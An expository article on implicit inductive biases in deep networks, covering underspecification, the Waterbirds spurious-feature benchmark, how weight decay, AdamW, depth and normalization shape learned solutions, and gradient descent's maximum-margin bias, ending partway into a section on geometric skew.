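# Implicit inductive biases in deep networks and why they often fail out of distribution

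## What training data leave undecided

The inductive bias of a learning procedure is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the training data. Every procedure has one, because a finite set of examples never determines the outputs for other inputs. In deep neural networks, much of this bias comes from choices that engineers made for convenience or speed. It can strongly affect how a network performs on data unlike its training data.

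A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input *x*, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label *y*, such as the name of an animal. ("Deep" means that the computation passes through many layers.) Each setting of the weights gives a function, and training is a search among these functions for one that matches a stock of labelled examples. The standard search is empirical risk minimization, which picks the weights with the smallest average error on the training set:

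$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, *n* is the number of examples, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For a modern network, many settings of the weights usually bring the loss close to zero, and these settings can give quite different answers on inputs outside the training set.

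Even a model with only two weights can fit its training data in many ways that give different predictions on new inputs. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and its only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). For the new input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 1, 2 and 5.

Something other than the data must determine which solution training reaches. A designer can leave the second weight out of the model, which builds an inductive bias into the architecture and gives (2, 0). A designer can instead add a penalty on the sum of squared weights. This is explicit regularization, a preference deliberately added to training. With a small penalty, training ends close to (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The most common version is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little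 at each training step.

Without the penalty, the model can be trained by plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Since both inputs equal 1, each step changes both weights by the same amount. A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1) again, although the loss has no term favoring small weights, while a run that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). This is implicit bias, a preference that comes from the optimizer, the initialization or the architecture rather than from a term in the loss. The result carries over to larger models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use it for a network in which only the last layer learns, where gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, that is, the smallest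 sum of squared weights.

*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) calls a bias hard if it rules functions out and soft if it only makes them less likely. Weight decay is soft, since a network can still learn large weights if they reduce the training loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Familiar data and unfamiliar data

Researchers usually test a trained network in distribution, on held-out examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source, such as another hospital or another kind of camera. Most training pipelines select for good in-distribution performance, which can leave OOD behaviour largely undetermined.

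Glowacki's own particle physics experiment is a small example. He trained networks to separate jets (sprays of particles in a collider) that begin with a gluon from jets that begin with a W boson. One version was penalized during training if its answer changed when he changed the jet's reference frame. In distribution, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 94.2% without the penalty and 94.0% with it. He then replaced the W bosons with top quarks and measured how often each network ranked a jet of one class above a jet of the other, where guessing scores 0.5. The plain version scored 0.42 and the penalized version 0.53. Neither is of much use for finding top quarks, and there were only three runs of each, but the difference could not be seen from their accuracy on familiar jets.

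A feature is a property of the input that a network can compute and use for its prediction. It is a core feature if its relation to the label holds in both training and the test setting, and a spurious feature if it predicts the label in training but that relation changes in the test setting. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a medical example in which many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that relies on the drain will do well on those images but badly on patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones it is meant to diagnose. The drain is spurious only relative to that use, and would be an excellent feature for counting treated patients.

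### Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They built it so that they would know exactly which feature is spurious (the background) and which is core (the bird). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear over land.

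That gives four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds over water and the 56 waterbirds in forests are the minority examples, meaning training examples in which the spurious feature is associated with the wrong label. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, where the same rule would be right half the time.

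Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so people who work with Waterbirds compute accuracy separately for each of the four groups and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. The scenery rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer image network, by ordinary empirical risk minimization, starting from weights pretrained on other images. The network classified every training image correctly in all four groups. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The average can stay high despite a weak group because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds in forests have a share of 1.2%, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

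### Two kinds of undecided data

Deleting the 240 minority examples leaves every waterbird over water and every landbird over land. The data are then fully ambiguous, because classifying by the bird and classifying by the background give the same label for every image. Lee and colleagues describe the same situation with cows on grass and camels on sand, where a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the ground would both be perfect. A single labeled image of a cow in a desert would show which classifier is right, but more cows on grass would not, and neither would held-out examples from the same source, because the two classifiers agree on those too.

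Lee and colleagues define the ε-optimal set as all functions whose expected loss on the training source is at most some small number ε. For fully ambiguous data, this set contains both rules even at ε = 0. Since both fit the data equally well, inductive bias or chance determines what the network learns.

They also ran the experiment, training only on the majority groups of Waterbirds. An ensemble of two networks trained in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% on the target data, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A rule based only on the background would have scored zero, so the networks had evidently learned something about the birds, but they tended to follow the background when it and the bird indicated different labels.

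With the minority examples left in, the scenery rule makes 240 mistakes in training and the bird rule can make none, so the data do reveal the core feature. But a large network can do equally well on the training set by relying on the scenery and memorizing the exceptions. This solution does worse only on new images, where memorized exceptions don't help. It would score about 95% on held-out data from the training source, against 100% for a perfect bird rule. An in-distribution test can therefore detect the difference, but only as a few points of average accuracy that are easy to attribute to something else.

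The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues classified all its minority training examples correctly but got up to 40% of new images in its worst group wrong. This suggests a mixture of the two solutions but doesn't prove it. That group had only 56 training images, spread over many species, so even a network that ignored backgrounds entirely might make some of these errors.

Arguments about inductive bias often fail to distinguish these two situations, and a result from one need not hold in the other. When the data are fully ambiguous, no training example contradicts the rule the bias favors. When a minority of examples do contradict it, the outcome can depend on how many there are, how long training lasts and how heavily the training procedure penalizes the extra complexity needed to memorize them.

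### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues, a large group mostly at Google, made this a general worry about applied machine learning. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. Their simplest example is a textbook epidemic model with no neural network, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, a β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives the same early growth as a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits that are identical on the observed data but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fit that the procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

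They trained the same deep network on the same data several times, changing little more than the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. After checking that the resulting networks did equally well on held-out data, they ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe one particular kind of behaviour. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not predict how well it would do on the pixelated images.

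The spread was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but it was clear in language tasks. The group made a hundred versions of BERT, a language model, by running its initial training five times and then doing twenty runs of further training on pronoun resolution from each result. All of them resolved pronouns with an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their treatment of gendered pronouns and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

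Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models trained with different starting weights or data orders had the same in-distribution accuracy, but their OOD accuracy differed by over 90 points in the most extreme case. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognizer built on a language model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, each with a different seed. Its word error rate varied between runs by 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate speech collection. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs began from identical weights, so the differences arose during a single pass through the data. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed still affected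 the gaps between groups of speakers, though less than before.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that a more familiar explanation, which they call structural failure, does not fully explain why networks fail out of distribution. Structural failure occurs when the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks, so the best possible predictor for the training source has to use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was worth using because the surgeons may have known things that the photographs did not show. But if structural failure were the only cause, they reason, two identically trained networks should fail in the same way, and theirs did not.

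Even when networks all fail alike, the data may have left them a choice. The data in Lee and colleagues' experiment were fully ambiguous by construction, yet their ensemble's worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, give or take a point, so repeated training evidently kept favouring the background. The fifty ImageNet networks also fell together by more than fifty points on pixelated images and differed from one another by only a few. Some of that shared fall must come from the detail that pixelation destroys, and some may come from a preference common to all fifty. Random seeds can explain the scatter between runs, but a preference that persists across seeds has to be explained by what the runs have in common: the penalty on the weights, the optimizer and the architecture. None of these contains any information about birds or lakes, so the open questions are how they favour one pattern over another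 and whether the patterns they favour still hold out of distribution.

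## What weight decay prefers

Of the three, the penalty on the weights is the easiest to analyse, because the designer writes it into the training objective. Training then minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where L(θ) is the average training loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, which scales the length of the step, becomes

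$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The right-hand form explains the name "weight decay". Each update multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and then takes the usual gradient step on the loss. A weight that doesn't affect the loss shrinks exponentially towards zero. Any other weight settles where ∇L = −λθ, so it keeps its size only if making it smaller would raise the training loss.

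In the one-example model of the previous section, the run from (3, 0) stayed far from (1, 1) because the loss could not change the difference between the two weights. Weight decay shrinks this difference at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it falls from 3 to 1.1 after 1,000 steps and to 0.02 after 5,000, and the weights end close to (1, 1) from any starting point.

The same formula has a statistical interpretation, which Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) call its standard motivation in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. Suppose the loss L is the negative log of the probability the network gives to the correct label, averaged over *n* examples. Suppose also that, before seeing any data, we expect each weight to come from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance 1/(nλ). Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the labels, exp(−nL), by the prior probability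 of the weights, which is proportional to exp(−nλ‖θ‖²/2). The weights that maximize this product are exactly those that minimize the penalized loss. The prior is the same for every weight, so it does not favour weights that respond to birds over weights that respond to lakes.

### L2 penalties and AdamW

Adding the penalty to the loss (L2 regularization) and shrinking the weights directly are equivalent only under plain gradient descent. Many large networks train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. If two weights are equal in size, but one has typical gradients of 10 and the other 0.1, the penalty shrinks the first a hundred times more slowly.

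Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of L2 coefficient makes an optimizer of this kind shrink all weights at the same rate. Their alternative, AdamW, applies the decay outside the division:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

Here m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On two datasets of small images, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with an L2 penalty.

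AdamW also has a different preference, which Loshchilov and Hutter derived for a simplified optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a fixed number sᵢ. With this optimizer, decoupled decay minimizes the loss plus (λ/2)Σsᵢθᵢ², which penalizes weights with large gradients more heavily. Adam changes its divisors at every step, so this result is only a guide to what AdamW does.

### Two features on different scales

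A model with two features can show how a preference for small weights can select a spurious feature. The core feature takes the values 1 and −1, and the spurious feature takes the values 3 and −3. In training they always have the same sign, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must be 1 when both are positive and −1 when both are negative. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, so the data don't determine which feature the model should use.

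The smallest such weights, by sum of squares, are (0.1, 0.3). The core feature contributes 0.1 to the output and the spurious feature contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the spurious feature changes sign in the test setting, the output becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model misclassifies the example.

If we now measure the spurious feature in units nine times larger, its values become 1/3 and −1/3. It carries the same information as before, but the smallest weights are now (0.9, 0.3), the core feature supplies 90% of the output, and flipping the spurious feature leaves an output of +0.8. The penalty depends on the units of the features, regardless of what the features mean.

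A feature of scale *s* needs a weight of c/s to make a contribution *c*, and weight decay gives that weight a penalty of (c/s)². The penalty for the same contribution is a ninth as large at scale 3 as at scale 1. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, dividing the contribution between both features gives a smaller total penalty than using one alone. The total is smallest when the ratio is proportional to s², here 9 to 1.

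Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help. If the loss is half the squared error, the penalized solution is w = x/(‖x‖² + λ), where x is (1, 3). Raising λ lowers the output below 1, but the spurious feature still accounts for 90% of it.

Putting all inputs on the same scale, as is common with images, removes this imbalance, but a spurious feature can still dominate if it appears in more inputs. Suppose one input carries the core feature and nine carry copies of the spurious one, all with values of 1 and −1. The smallest weights that fit the labels are 0.1 on each of the ten inputs, so the spurious feature again supplies 90% of the output. A lake that fills most of a photograph could have this kind of advantage over a bird in the corner.

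Minority examples change the result because they add information about which weights fit, though a strong enough penalty can override it. If the spurious feature in the version with scales 1 and 3 has the wrong sign in 5% of training examples, as in Waterbirds, only the weights (1, 0) fit every example. With λ = 0.01, training ends near (0.95, 0.01), and the output on minority examples is about 0.91 where it should be 1. With λ = 1, training ends near (0.21, 0.21), and the output on those examples is about −0.42. The output on minority examples has the wrong sign once λ exceeds roughly 0.24.

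This model has no spare capacity for memorizing exceptions, so the calculation does not show that weak decay is best for a deep network, where decay also penalizes memorizing. Only experiments can determine the net effect outside the training distribution, which a later section covers.

### What depth changes

In a deep network, an input affects the output through products of several weights. The simplest version replaces each weight *w* with a product *uv* and applies decay to *u* and *v* separately. The model can still compute the same functions, but weight decay now favors different ones.

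For any *u* and *v*, the square (|u| − |v|)² is at least zero, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2) \ge \lambda|uv|$$

The two sides are equal when |u| = |v|, so the smallest possible penalty for a weight *w* = *uv* is λ|w|. Minimizing the penalty on *u* and *v* is therefore equivalent to penalizing the absolute value of their product. Training also moves *u* and *v* towards equal magnitude. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss changes u² and v² by the same amount, so only decay affects the difference between them, which shrinks as exp(−2λt), where *t* is training time.

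An absolute-value penalty adds *c*/*s* for a contribution *c* from a feature of scale *s*. The penalty no longer grows faster than the contribution, so splitting the output between features doesn't lower it, and the whole output comes from the feature with the larger scale. In the example, the weights become (0, 1/3), whose absolute values sum to 0.33, compared with 0.4 for (0.1, 0.3) and 1 for the core feature alone. The model now ignores the core feature, and flipping the sign of the spurious one changes the output from 1 to −1.

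The table compares this with the earlier result and an idealized AdamW. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the scale of its feature, so the AdamW row uses Loshchilov and Hutter's simplified penalty with sᵢ equal to that scale.

| Penalty | Weights at spurious scale 3 | Output after flip | Weights at spurious scale 1/3 | Output after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.8 |
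| Idealized AdamW | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) | +0.5 |
| Decay on *u* and *v* | (0, 1/3) | −1 | (1, 0) | +1 |

AdamW softens the dependence on units, and the product makes the choice all-or-nothing. In every row, the larger-scale feature supplies most of the output.

Extra depth, meaning more factors per weight, weakens the influence of scale but makes training more likely to stay with whichever feature it picked up first. If each weight is a product of *L* factors, the smallest penalty that can produce a weight *w* is proportional to |w|^(2/L). The penalty for using the core feature alone is nine times that for using the spurious feature alone when *L* = 1, three times when *L* = 2, and only about 1.7 times when *L* = 4. But with more than two factors, each one-feature solution is also a local minimum, meaning that every small change to it raises the penalized loss.

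### Low-rank matrices

Real layers multiply matrices rather than single numbers, and the same argument has a matrix version. Any matrix splits into separate channels, each of which detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. The strength of a channel is called a singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of channels whose strength is not zero. If a matrix W is a product ABᵀ, then

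$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right) \ge \lambda\sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. Their sum is called the nuclear norm. It acts on channels as the absolute value acted on features, and tends to set the weak ones to exactly zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues proved two results about this inequality. If the loss is differentiable and λ is above zero, every local minimum of the loss with weight decay on A and B is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, among matrices of the rank that A and B allow. If training takes very small steps and the factors stay bounded, the gap between the two sides of the inequality closes exponentially fast. The pressure towards low rank therefore begins long before training converges, which matters for language models because their training usually stops before convergence.

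They also solved a two-layer linear network exactly, assuming squared error, enough hidden units, and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. A channel with strength *s* in the data ends with strength s − λ if *s* is above λ, and zero otherwise. For example, if the data strengths are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and λ is 0.4, three channels remain, with strengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In a network with a single weight matrix, decay divides every strength by 1 + λ and removes none.

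Weight decay therefore removes channels that are weakly related to the output in the training set. This is useful when those channels are noise. But a core feature can also be weakly related to the label in training, perhaps because it varied little in the data, and the penalty would remove it too.

The proofs require that the two matrices be multiplied with no nonlinear operation between them. Most layers of a deep network don't meet this condition, but attention layers do. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, use attention to let each word draw on other words. The product of the query and key matrices determines which words to draw on, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what information to take from them.

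The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) extends the rule for *L* factors to matrices, but describes the rule as carrying over to networks with nonlinear layers only under specific circumstances. A review of the field, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), likewise places the known links between decay and rank in "idealized settings". In one experiment with nonlinear networks on a single dataset, *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) found that weights lined up with the features they act on at a decay of 0.001 but not at 0.0001 or below. The paper ties this pattern to low rank.

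Kobayashi and colleagues tested their prediction on a language model with 125 million weights. They varied decay only in the attention layers and measured the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. Stronger decay reduced this share, noticeably at the usual setting of 0.1. They also examined the trained weights of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and found the factors close to balance. This means the penalty on the factors was acting as a nuclear-norm penalty, but not necessarily that the matrices had low rank.

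In a larger study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with a billion weights. They confirmed that rank falls as decay rises, but at the usual decay of 0.1, the query-key and value-projection products were both still almost full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query-key product had fallen by about half, while the value-projection product was still close to full rank. Weight decay therefore does favor low rank in attention layers, but at its usual strength this preference may have little effect.

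### Weights that feed a normalization layer

Contrary to what the account so far assumes, shrinking the weights in much of a modern network doesn't change the function, because normalization layers rescale the signals that pass through them. Batch normalization, for example, takes the input to each unit, subtracts its average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights leading into the unit double, the input, its average and its standard deviation all double, so the normalized value stays the same.

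van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence for decay. Training can make the penalty on such weights as small as it likes by scaling them down, without changing anything that the network computes. The penalty therefore cannot make the function simpler or favour one function over another.

Decay still affects training, because it changes how far each step turns the weights. When the weights double, the gradient halves, since a given change now makes half as much difference to the normalized output. A step of a given length also turns a vector of twice the length only half as far. Together, these make a gradient step a quarter as effective, so the effective learning rate is

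$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Under Adam it is η/‖w‖, because Adam cancels the change in the gradient's size. Without decay, noise in the gradients makes the weights grow and learning slows down. With decay, growth and shrinkage reach a balance. In van Laarhoven's simple model of this balance, the length of the weight vector is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints √(η/λ) at this point, but its own conclusion, that halving η makes up for doubling λ, requires the product.)

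His experiments on small photographs are consistent with this. Test error was roughly constant across combinations of η and λ that gave the same effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the strength of decay had almost no effect, except at very high settings.

Two papers from the following year reached the same conclusion by imitating decay. *Norm matters* (2018) trained a batch-normalized image network without decay, adjusted the learning rate to match the effective steps of a run with decay, and obtained similar accuracy. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data without decay, and that the schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of decay's benefit in batch-normalized networks. It suggests that larger effective steps help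 by making training noisier. If so, an explicit penalty affects the result mainly through the optimizer, as an implicit bias.

Weight decay can still affect which features a normalized model uses if the decay also applies to a learned scale. Suppose the two-feature model divides its weight vector by its length and then multiplies the result by a learned number, called a gain. Decay on the weights no longer favours either using the core feature alone or mixing the features in the ratio 1 to 3. But the first solution needs a gain of 1 and the second a gain of only about 0.32, so decay on the gain would favour the mixture, which draws 90% of its output from the spurious feature. Designers often exempt gains from decay, as van Laarhoven did. But the output layer usually has no normalization after it, so the original argument still applies there.

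### Stability in language models

The size of a language model's weights also seems to depend on the training settings rather than the data. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) describes a balance between gradient noise, which expands the weights, and decay, which shrinks them, that sets the length of the weight vector. In a run with 1.2 billion weights, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found that the length of attention weights rose and fell with the learning rate. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective steps shrank. The run with decay started with a higher loss than the run without it but ended with a lower one.

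If decay helps mainly by controlling the size of steps, other ways of controlling it should work as well. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compared decay with resetting the weights to a fixed length after each update, which exerts no continuing pull towards small weights. Under a common learning-rate schedule, the fixed-length run was behind at first but then overtook the run with decay.

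Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, instead weakened the decay towards the end of training. Constant decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, so on the loss a(w − c)²/2, whose minimum is at *c*, training settles at ac/(a + λ). Apte multiplied the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so that it fades as the steps get smaller, and proved that training then reaches the minimum when the loss has a single, well-defined one. In a language model with about 930 million weights, this version needed 264,000 steps to match the best loss that ordinary decay had reached in 374,000. Both runs used the same λ, so some of the gain may come from applying less decay in total, and a lower constant λ might also have achieved that part.

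Practitioners often say that decay stabilizes training, but two studies from 2026 complicate this. In one of them, *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent diverges once sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The sharpness of a network in training tends to rise to about that limit and stay near it. Decay slowed the rise in every network they tried. In convolutional networks, which are designed for images, it also damped the oscillations around the limit. In plain fully connected networks with a limit of 100, a decay of 0.02 should have lowered the limit only to 99.98, but sharpness settled near 80. Some steps still raised the loss in these networks, so low sharpness did not mean smooth training. All the networks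 were small and trained on 5,000 images, with the whole training set used in every step, so the results may not carry over to language models.

*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) includes a language model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and attributes sudden jumps in the loss to decay and normalization acting together. In a small network without normalization, decay did not reliably cause such jumps at a modest learning rate. A natural explanation is that the effective learning rate rises as normalized weights shrink. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) had already pointed out that this rate grows without bound as the length of the weights approaches zero, until training fails. The same decay setting can therefore steady training or disrupt it, depending on the architecture and on how far the weights shrink.

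### Plasticity

Decay also affects how well a trained language model adapts to new data in further training, which Han and colleagues call plasticity. They trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion weights at different strengths of decay, then trained each one further on twelve tasks, including reasoning problems, and tested it on those tasks.

Models trained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 generally did better after this further training, even when they had looked worse before it. The clearest case is a billion-weight OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per weight, a long run for its size. Before further training, its loss on held-out text was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After further training on reasoning tasks, the model with a decay of 0.3 was the most accurate, and the model with 0.1, which had started with the lowest loss, was noticeably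 less accurate than the other two.

Han and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the benefit of stronger weight decay. With stronger decay, a simple linear classifier could predict the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal activations, the attention matrices had lower rank, and the gap between training and held-out loss was smaller. They did not vary any of these separately from decay, so the experiments don't show which of them, if any, produces the benefit.

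Plasticity also differs from reliance on core features. The further training used examples from the same task as the test, and those examples could correct a preference left over from the first stage. A model applied to unfamiliar data without retraining gets no such correction. Making information inside the model easier to access also doesn't determine which information the model will use, since decay could make a spurious feature easier to read along with the core one.

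## What gradient descent prefers, and how a wide margin can rest on a spurious feature

Gradient descent prefers small weights even without weight decay. In the one-example model of the first section, it started from zero and found the exact fit with the smallest norm. That model used squared error, which reaches its minimum at finite weights, but classifiers usually train on the logistic loss (or cross-entropy, its version for many classes). For an example with label *y* = ±1 and output *f*, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)), which approaches zero as *yf* grows but never reaches it. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit.

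The predicted label depends only on the sign of the output, and in a linear model scaling the weights does not change that sign. What matters is the direction in which the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction for linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear model classifies perfectly. They proved that after *t* steps the weights are

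$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln *t*, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. The result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough and the loss has an exponential tail.

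The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, and example *i* lies at distance yᵢw·xᵢ/‖w‖. If we scale the weights so that the smallest yᵢw·xᵢ equals 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints give the widest margin.

The proof depends on which examples still affect the weights late in training. Under the exponential loss e^(−yf), each example pulls the weights towards its own input with a strength of e^(−yf). Suppose the weight vector has length 20 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary. Their outputs are 20 and 30, so the farther example pulls about 22,000 times less strongly. Late updates therefore come almost entirely from the nearest examples, known as support vectors. The weight vector becomes a weighted sum of these, which characterizes the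 maximum-margin solution. The starting weights stop mattering because the sum of later updates is so much larger. With squared error, the run that began at (3, 0) kept its initial offset.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/*t*, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/ln *t*, so an error reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps to halve. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is one reason training can keep improving a classifier long after it stops making training errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training as growth in the norm of the weights combined with a slow rotation of their direction.

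The theorem also connects gradient descent to weight decay. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that, as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the logistic solution approaches the same maximum-margin direction. A penalty that stays above zero generally gives a different direction, as does a different optimizer. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes a margin based on the sum of absolute weights, and Adam's adaptive steps also change the direction.

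A wide margin is usually a good sign for in-distribution accuracy. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the theorem with standard bounds showing that large-margin predictors generalize well. But those bounds apply only to new examples from the training distribution.

### Margins in deep networks

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that linear networks of any depth, which multiply weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, converge to the same maximum-margin direction. This holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the output, but not for losses with heavier tails.

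The main results for nonlinear networks require homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights by *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*. A fully connected network has this property if it has no bias terms and uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) states the corresponding margin problem, which is to minimize ½‖θ‖² over the weights θ while keeping yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) at least 1 for every training example.

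The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case because training leads towards a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every widest-margin solution meets but other points can meet too. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the result to a family of optimizers that use different norms to measure the length of a step. If the direction of the weights has a limit, that limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem in the optimizer's norm. Networks with attention layers or ordinary bias terms are generally not homogeneous, so the theorem is at best a guide for most networks in current use.

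The norm covers all the weights, so the earlier result about depth still applies. If each weight is a product *uv*, the margin problem favours a small sum of absolute weights and tends to use few features. In a fully connected linear network with one output, the matrices multiply out to a single row, whose only singular value is its length. The margin problem then favours a small sum of squares again, as Nacson and colleagues found.

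### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked when a preference for wide margins leads to reliance on a spurious feature. It does not in their simplest dataset, where the core feature always equals the label and the spurious feature usually does. With the core feature written first, the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the negative examples are at (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The widest-margin classifier has the smallest weights (w₁, w₂) that satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. These are (1, 0), so the classifier ignores the spurious feature.

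The maximum-margin classifier thus ignores the spurious feature, even if only one example in a million is at (1, −1), because the margin depends on where the examples are, not how many there are. Deleting all the minority examples makes the data fully ambiguous and changes the solution to (0.5, 0.5).

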